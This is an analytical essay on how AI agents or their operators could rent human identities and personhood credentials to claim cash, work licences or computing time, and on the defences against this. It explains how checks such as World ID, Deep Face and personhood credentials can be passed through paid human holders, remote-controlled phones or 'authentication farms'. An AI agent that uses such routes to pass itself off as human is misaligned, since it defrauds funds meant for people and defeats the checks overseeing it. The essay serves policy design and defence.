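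If AI agents had property rights, they would need fewer human nominees. An agent could buy a warehouse in its own name, for example. It would still need a human to collect a basic income or any other payment reserved for people, and it might have more money of its own to pay that person. Property rights for AI would therefore do little to protect Daniel's $100, and could make it easier for an agent to outbid him.

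An advantage of keeping the present rule is that no court will hear a claim from an agent that acts for itself, so a human who holds a flat for such an agent could simply keep it. If the agent works for a firm, though, the firm itself could sue in a country like England.

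## Checks and rules that make renting harder

A court's refusal to hear an agent's claim has no effect until the holder breaks the deal, and many holders never will. Other defences try to disrupt the deal earlier, most often by requiring the holder to appear repeatedly.

### Making the holder turn up

Repeated selfies stop thieves and hinder buyers, but not renters. Device binding also requires Daniel's phone. The account's private key stays inside the phone's security chip, so he can't send it to the company as he could a password. But he can leave the phone with the company, or install a program that lets the company control it from abroad, as laptop farms do with employers' computers.

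World launched its own continuing checks in April 2026. Value The Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* says one feature, "human continuity", verifies that the same individual is present across sessions or actions. World's press release uses the phrase more loosely. In its Docusign example, a person may perform an action or delegate it, as long as the action ties back to a verified human. Under this looser meaning, an agent that Daniel has authorised passes every time.

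Deep Face, which Zoom has built into its meetings, is stricter. It compares the image that World's scanner signed when the participant registered, a live selfie from the participant's device, and the video frame that the other participants see. A deepfake of Daniel would fail, but Daniel himself would pass even if he were reading out an agent's answers, and he could do it from almost anywhere. Biometric Update reported that Alex Blania, who runs the company behind World, completed the check from a hospital bed during the launch.

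Developers can now also make an agent stop until a human verifies. This leaves a record that somebody was there, but the record doesn't show whether that person understood the decision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the concern that people will hand over one task after another until they only approve plans that an AI has started. It describes a possible future of the "human as biometric signal", a role that someone who rents out an account has from the start.

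WorldDAO's *World ID*, an older description of World's system, recommended face checks on a phone only for lower stakes, because a service can't be sure that the phone is running the right program. For higher stakes, the person would return to the scanner. But the IDs had no default expiry date, so many holders might never have to go back, and the document said the system's defences couldn't fully stop people from bribing one another. Return visits may also become harder, because Biometric Update reports that World plans to shrink its presence in most of its markets and concentrate on five rich countries. World is, however, adapting the scanner for self-service.

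Same-time gatherings need no biometric scanner. In *Proof of Personhood*, Ford (2021) describes a lobby whose doors close at a set deadline. An organiser then scans one code for each person as they leave. Other towns hold their gatherings at the same hour, so nobody can attend two. This protects privacy because the organisers don't need anyone's name, but it also means they can't recognise Daniel next month. The company could give him a code from its own phone this time and send somebody cheaper next time. Ford lists bought participation as an open problem.

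A holder who wants to pass all these checks can do so, so they deter renting mainly by taking up the holder's time. Suppose a monthly gathering takes Daniel four hours, including the journey, and he values his time at $10 an hour. The least he would accept for renting out his account rises by $40, from $23 to $63. If the account brings in $100, the company can pay him at most $60, so they can't agree on a deal. If it brings in $200, the company can pay up to $160, and a deal is still possible. Every honest claimant also loses $40 worth of time a month, and the loss is greater for someone who can't leave a sick parent or who lives far from the meeting. Unannounced selfie checks also burden honest claimants, since a bus driver, for example, can't answer one in the middle of a shift.

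Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested such checks in two large randomised trials in India. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric payment cards cut the share of public-works wages that went missing by about 41%, without shutting out workers. In Jharkhand, people had to pass a fingerprint check to collect subsidised food. The check by itself didn't reduce losses, and it cut benefits by about 10% for people who hadn't previously linked an ID.

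The difference is probably due to how the money and food went missing. Much of the theft in Andhra Pradesh involved claims for work that nobody had done, whereas shopkeepers in Jharkhand were giving real customers less than their ration. A fingerprint check can't stop a shopkeeper from keeping part of a real customer's rice. Daniel's company similarly takes its $70 from someone who has passed the check.

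### What a personhood credential can promise

Adler and colleagues rely on AI being unable to appear in person as a human or break modern cryptography. In one version of their proposal, a tax office checks that Daniel is a real person who has no earlier credential from it, then adds a public key from his phone to a list. When he visits a website, his phone proves that it holds the private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. It also computes a pseudonym specific to that website, which stays the same on every visit. A forum can therefore count Daniel once and ban him for good, but the forum and the fund can't discover that he uses both. The tax office doesn't learn which websites he visits.

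Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, which would have to expire or require its holder to prove their identity again. Issuers can't easily check that the original person still holds the credential without identifying them, so Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may prefer a short expiry date. If credentials last a month, a buyer has to bring the seller back every month and is effectively renting the credential.

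They admit that preventing people from transferring credentials is difficult. They also expect "authentication farms" to appear if people can lend credentials secretly or use one to verify many accounts. Workers would pass the personhood check and hand the account to a bot, just as bots today pay humans a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. Their main answer is to limit each credential to a few accounts. A website that bans delegation could also look for signs of it, such as round-the-clock activity, though this would also flag some people with insomnia.

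Adler and colleagues expect scarcity to raise the price of a credential, because a person who has only one gives up more by selling it, though this doesn't apply to people who would never have used it. But to keep power from being concentrated, they also want several competing issuers, which would make credentials less scarce. They note that a website that accepted three issuers could end up with three accounts per person. Daniel could keep one for himself and rent out the other two, as couriers do with accounts on platforms they don't ride for. A fund could avoid this by accepting a single issuer, but then anyone who distrusts that issuer, or whom it turns away, would lose the money.

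In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Buterin (2025) objects to the rule of one identity per person even when zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs hide who that person is. Most people can open about five Google accounts today and use one of them under a false name. If every website allows each person only one account, they lose the protection of a false name. A government or an employer can also force people to reveal the secret that links their accounts. The rule also leads to errors, because a stateless person may have no passport, a dual citizen may have two, and an injury can make a biometric scan fail.

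Buterin would prefer many kinds of identity, none of them close to universal. For a basic income, he argues that the first identity should be free and each further one should cost more, ideally so that *N* identities cost *N*². If the unit is $1, ten identities cost $100 and a hundred cost $10,000. This makes it expensive for one person to get a hundred identities. But a renter can pay $30 each to a hundred people who got their first identity free. That comes to $3,000, and the price per identity stays at $30 until willing people become hard to find.

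Other critics worry about what a credential would lead to. Downes, a writer on education, thought abuse was almost certain, because it is a tiny step from proving in person that you are human to proving that you are an adult, a citizen or a member of a political party. Adler and colleagues themselves point out that around 850 million people have no official identity document. If a fund required a credential based on such documents, these people would get nothing, and many would accept an offer to arrange the paperwork for a share of the money.

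Nobody yet knows from experience how often people would lend such credentials. British Columbia was issuing something similar in 2024, but in November 2026 Porcelli still described personhood credentials as a concept and framework that nobody had deployed.

### Finding out who decides and who profits

A fund can look for renters by tracing transfers between accounts, as Arbitrum did with its farmers, but innocent transfers can look like renting. If fifty tenants pay the same landlord on the day the money arrives, their accounts look much like fifty rented ones, and so do the accounts of a family that moves all its money into the grandmother's. If the fund uses personhood credentials, tracing transfers would also require it to give up some of the privacy it promised.

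Looking for fraud too eagerly can harm innocent people, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, often because of a missing document or a small mistake, and demanded that many repay their entire benefit. It had treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Families lost their savings and homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. People who live on a payment can't easily do without it while they appeal, so a wrongful freeze hurts them far more than it hurts a company with a thousand accounts. A fund could reduce the damage by continuing to pay until it had evidence of a private deal, though it would lose a few more months of payments to real renters.

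Any test of control needs an exception for carers. For people who can't manage their benefits, the US Social Security system appoints a representative payee, who receives the money, must spend it on the beneficiary's needs and must keep records. A relative generally can't charge for this, and approved organisations can charge only a capped fee. These rules let someone else make the decisions as long as the money benefits the person entitled to it. A fund could apply the same rules to software. If an assistant could collect Daniel's $100 but charge at most $5, a company that kept $70 would clearly be breaking the rules, even if Daniel had agreed to it. Some payees steal from the people they look after, and checking their records takes staff, but under this system helpers don't come under suspicion just for managing someone else's money.

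Making a platform or employer liable moves the cost of checking to a business that can afford it. How well this works depends on what the business has to check. Many American employers use E-Verify, a government service that compares a new worker's details with official records. The research firm Westat estimated in 2009 that about 54% of the unauthorised workers whom employers checked got through, even though the employers had done what the law required. Most of these workers used somebody else's details, which matched the records.

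Liability can still change behaviour. Arizona made E-Verify compulsory from 2008 and threatened to revoke the business licences of employers who knowingly hired unauthorised workers. Magnus Lofstrom, Sarah Bohn and Steven Raphael estimated in 2011 that the law reduced the state's unauthorised population by about 92,000, or 17%. They also found that many of those who stayed moved into self-employment, where no employer checked them. A platform that pays a large fine for each rented account might likewise turn away people with unusual documents, including many who qualify.

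A victim of an AI agent's actions needs a person they can find and hold liable, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential doesn't provide one. Renée DiResta, one of their co-authors, calls in Noema for an accountable person, but that person could be Daniel, and a victim would recover little from his $30 a month. Holding the company that recruited him liable would be more useful.

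Recruiters are also easier to catch than holders, because they have to advertise. An investigator can answer the advert, as the journalists who went undercover in the AI-training market did. The police stings on Chicago gun dealers suggest that even a few such operations can have a large effect. Stings burden honest claimants unusually little, because they take none of their time and collect no data about them. They work less well when the recruiter is abroad or is software that its operator can quickly replace.

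Holders already know about the deal, so a fund could pay them to report it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds uncovered at large American health care companies, where the law often gives an informer a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Cartels are a closer comparison, since the people who know about a cartel are usually guilty themselves. In 1993 the United States expanded its amnesty for the first cartel member to confess. Nathan Miller found that discoveries of cartels then rose and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the offer first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

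Suppose the fund promises immunity and 15% of whatever it recovers from the renter. The company keeps $70 a month from each holder, or $840 a year, so the reward is $126 for every holder it has had for a year. After allowing for his time and the risk of a penalty, Daniel gains $7 a month from his deal, which is worth $700 to him today given how he values future income. He does better by reporting once the company has had six holders for a year. With a thousand holders, the reward is $126,000, and any of them could claim it.

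Such a reward is a much bigger threat to an organiser than to a man who rents his cousin's account. It is worthless if the renter is an anonymous program that has already moved the money. The fund could offer a fixed $700 instead, but then Daniel and a friend could stage a rental and split the payment. The fund would also receive false reports, as LayerZero did when it offered bounties, including some from relatives who had quarrelled with a carer.

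### Entitlements that leave a renter little to gain

A fund can avoid much of this policing by changing what it gives people. The table applies the earlier rent model to other entitlements, using the same invented costs of $40 a month for the renter and $23 for the holder.

| Entitlement (dollars a month) | Worth to the holder | Worth to an agent's operator | Most the operator would pay | Least an informed holder would accept |
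|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 200 | 200 | 160 | 223 |
| Work licence | 200 | 1,000 | 960 | 223 |
| Work licence limited to 160 hours | 200 | 222 | 182 | 223 |
| Medical care | 200 | 0 | Nothing | 223 |
| Computing time | 50 | 200 | 160 | 73 |

Only the unlimited licence and the computing time are worth renting from an informed holder, because an agent can get much more out of them than the holder can. An agent has more use for computing power than almost any human, which is a problem if universal access to it is meant to share the wealth that AI creates. Letting people sell their computing time openly would help, since Daniel could then get the market price without a secret deal.

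AI agents can't use medical care, because software has no body to treat. Another human might still want to borrow Daniel's insurance card, so the clinic has to check the patient's identity. Buterin suggests "universal basic services" such as a limited number of free transactions in an app, but agents can use those as easily as people can. Providing benefits as services instead of cash also gives honest people less freedom, as food stamps do when a family needs to pay the electricity bill.

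The limit of 160 hours works because the agent in this example earns its $1,000 by running for all 720 hours of the month. If it earned the same amount in 160 hours, the limit would achieve nothing, and the regulator would have to cap earnings instead. Any cap below $263 a month would stop an informed holder from renting, but it would also stop a gifted human from earning more than the cap. Either limit requires someone to add up Daniel's hours or earnings across all platforms. If he uses a credential that gives each platform a different pseudonym, his total starts from zero on each one.

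Renting is also harder when people are paid regularly instead of all at once. Daniel values $200 a month for ever at $20,000 today. If he received that sum in shares, a renter would need him only once, to sign them over, instead of every month. Russia distributed wealth this way in 1992, when it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people soon sold their vouchers cheaply or handed them to investment funds that later collapsed. Alaska instead invests its oil money in a fund that residents can't sell, and pays each of them a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. This protects residents, but they also can't sell a share of the fund to start a business or leave one to a child.

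Keeping payments small also gives some protection. With the costs in the table, a payment below $63 a month leaves nothing for the renter and the holder to divide, even when the holder would never have claimed it. But $60 a month isn't much support, and Idena's operators found it worthwhile to collect a median of $14 because their costs were far lower. A renter can also combine entitlements. If ten funds each paid $20 a month, the company could collect $200 through Daniel while paying for his time only once, and the funds couldn't tell that the same credential was behind all ten accounts.

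People who would never have claimed the cash would still rent out their identities for $23. A fund can shrink this group by paying people automatically, as Finland did in its trial, instead of waiting for them to apply. That requires a good population register, which some of the poorest countries lack. People missing from a register are often those who most need the money.

Work licences need a different solution, because automatic enrolment doesn't reduce what an agent can earn with one. A government could let agents work openly and tax what they earn. An operator who rents a licence from an informed holder keeps at most $737 a month. With an agent working openly, the same operator would have $990 before tax, and would be better off paying any tax under $253 than renting. The tax could therefore be more than the $200 a human would have earned with the licence. The government could pay out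 the revenue as cash, which informed people have little reason to rent out.

A tax that applies only to AI would give operators a reason to use straw workers, though. If someone with no other use for a licence rents out their name for $23, the operator keeps $937 by passing off the agent's income as human income. This is more profitable than paying the tax once the tax exceeds $53. Taxing all earnings at the same rate removes the reason to lie about who did the work. A 20% tax would take $200 from the agent's $1,000 and $40 from a human's $200. If there were one agent for every human, each human could receive $240 back and end up with $400, as long as people could still find work alongside the agents. Operators could still move their profits to another country, as companies do now, and the government would still have to make sure that nobody collected the payment twice.
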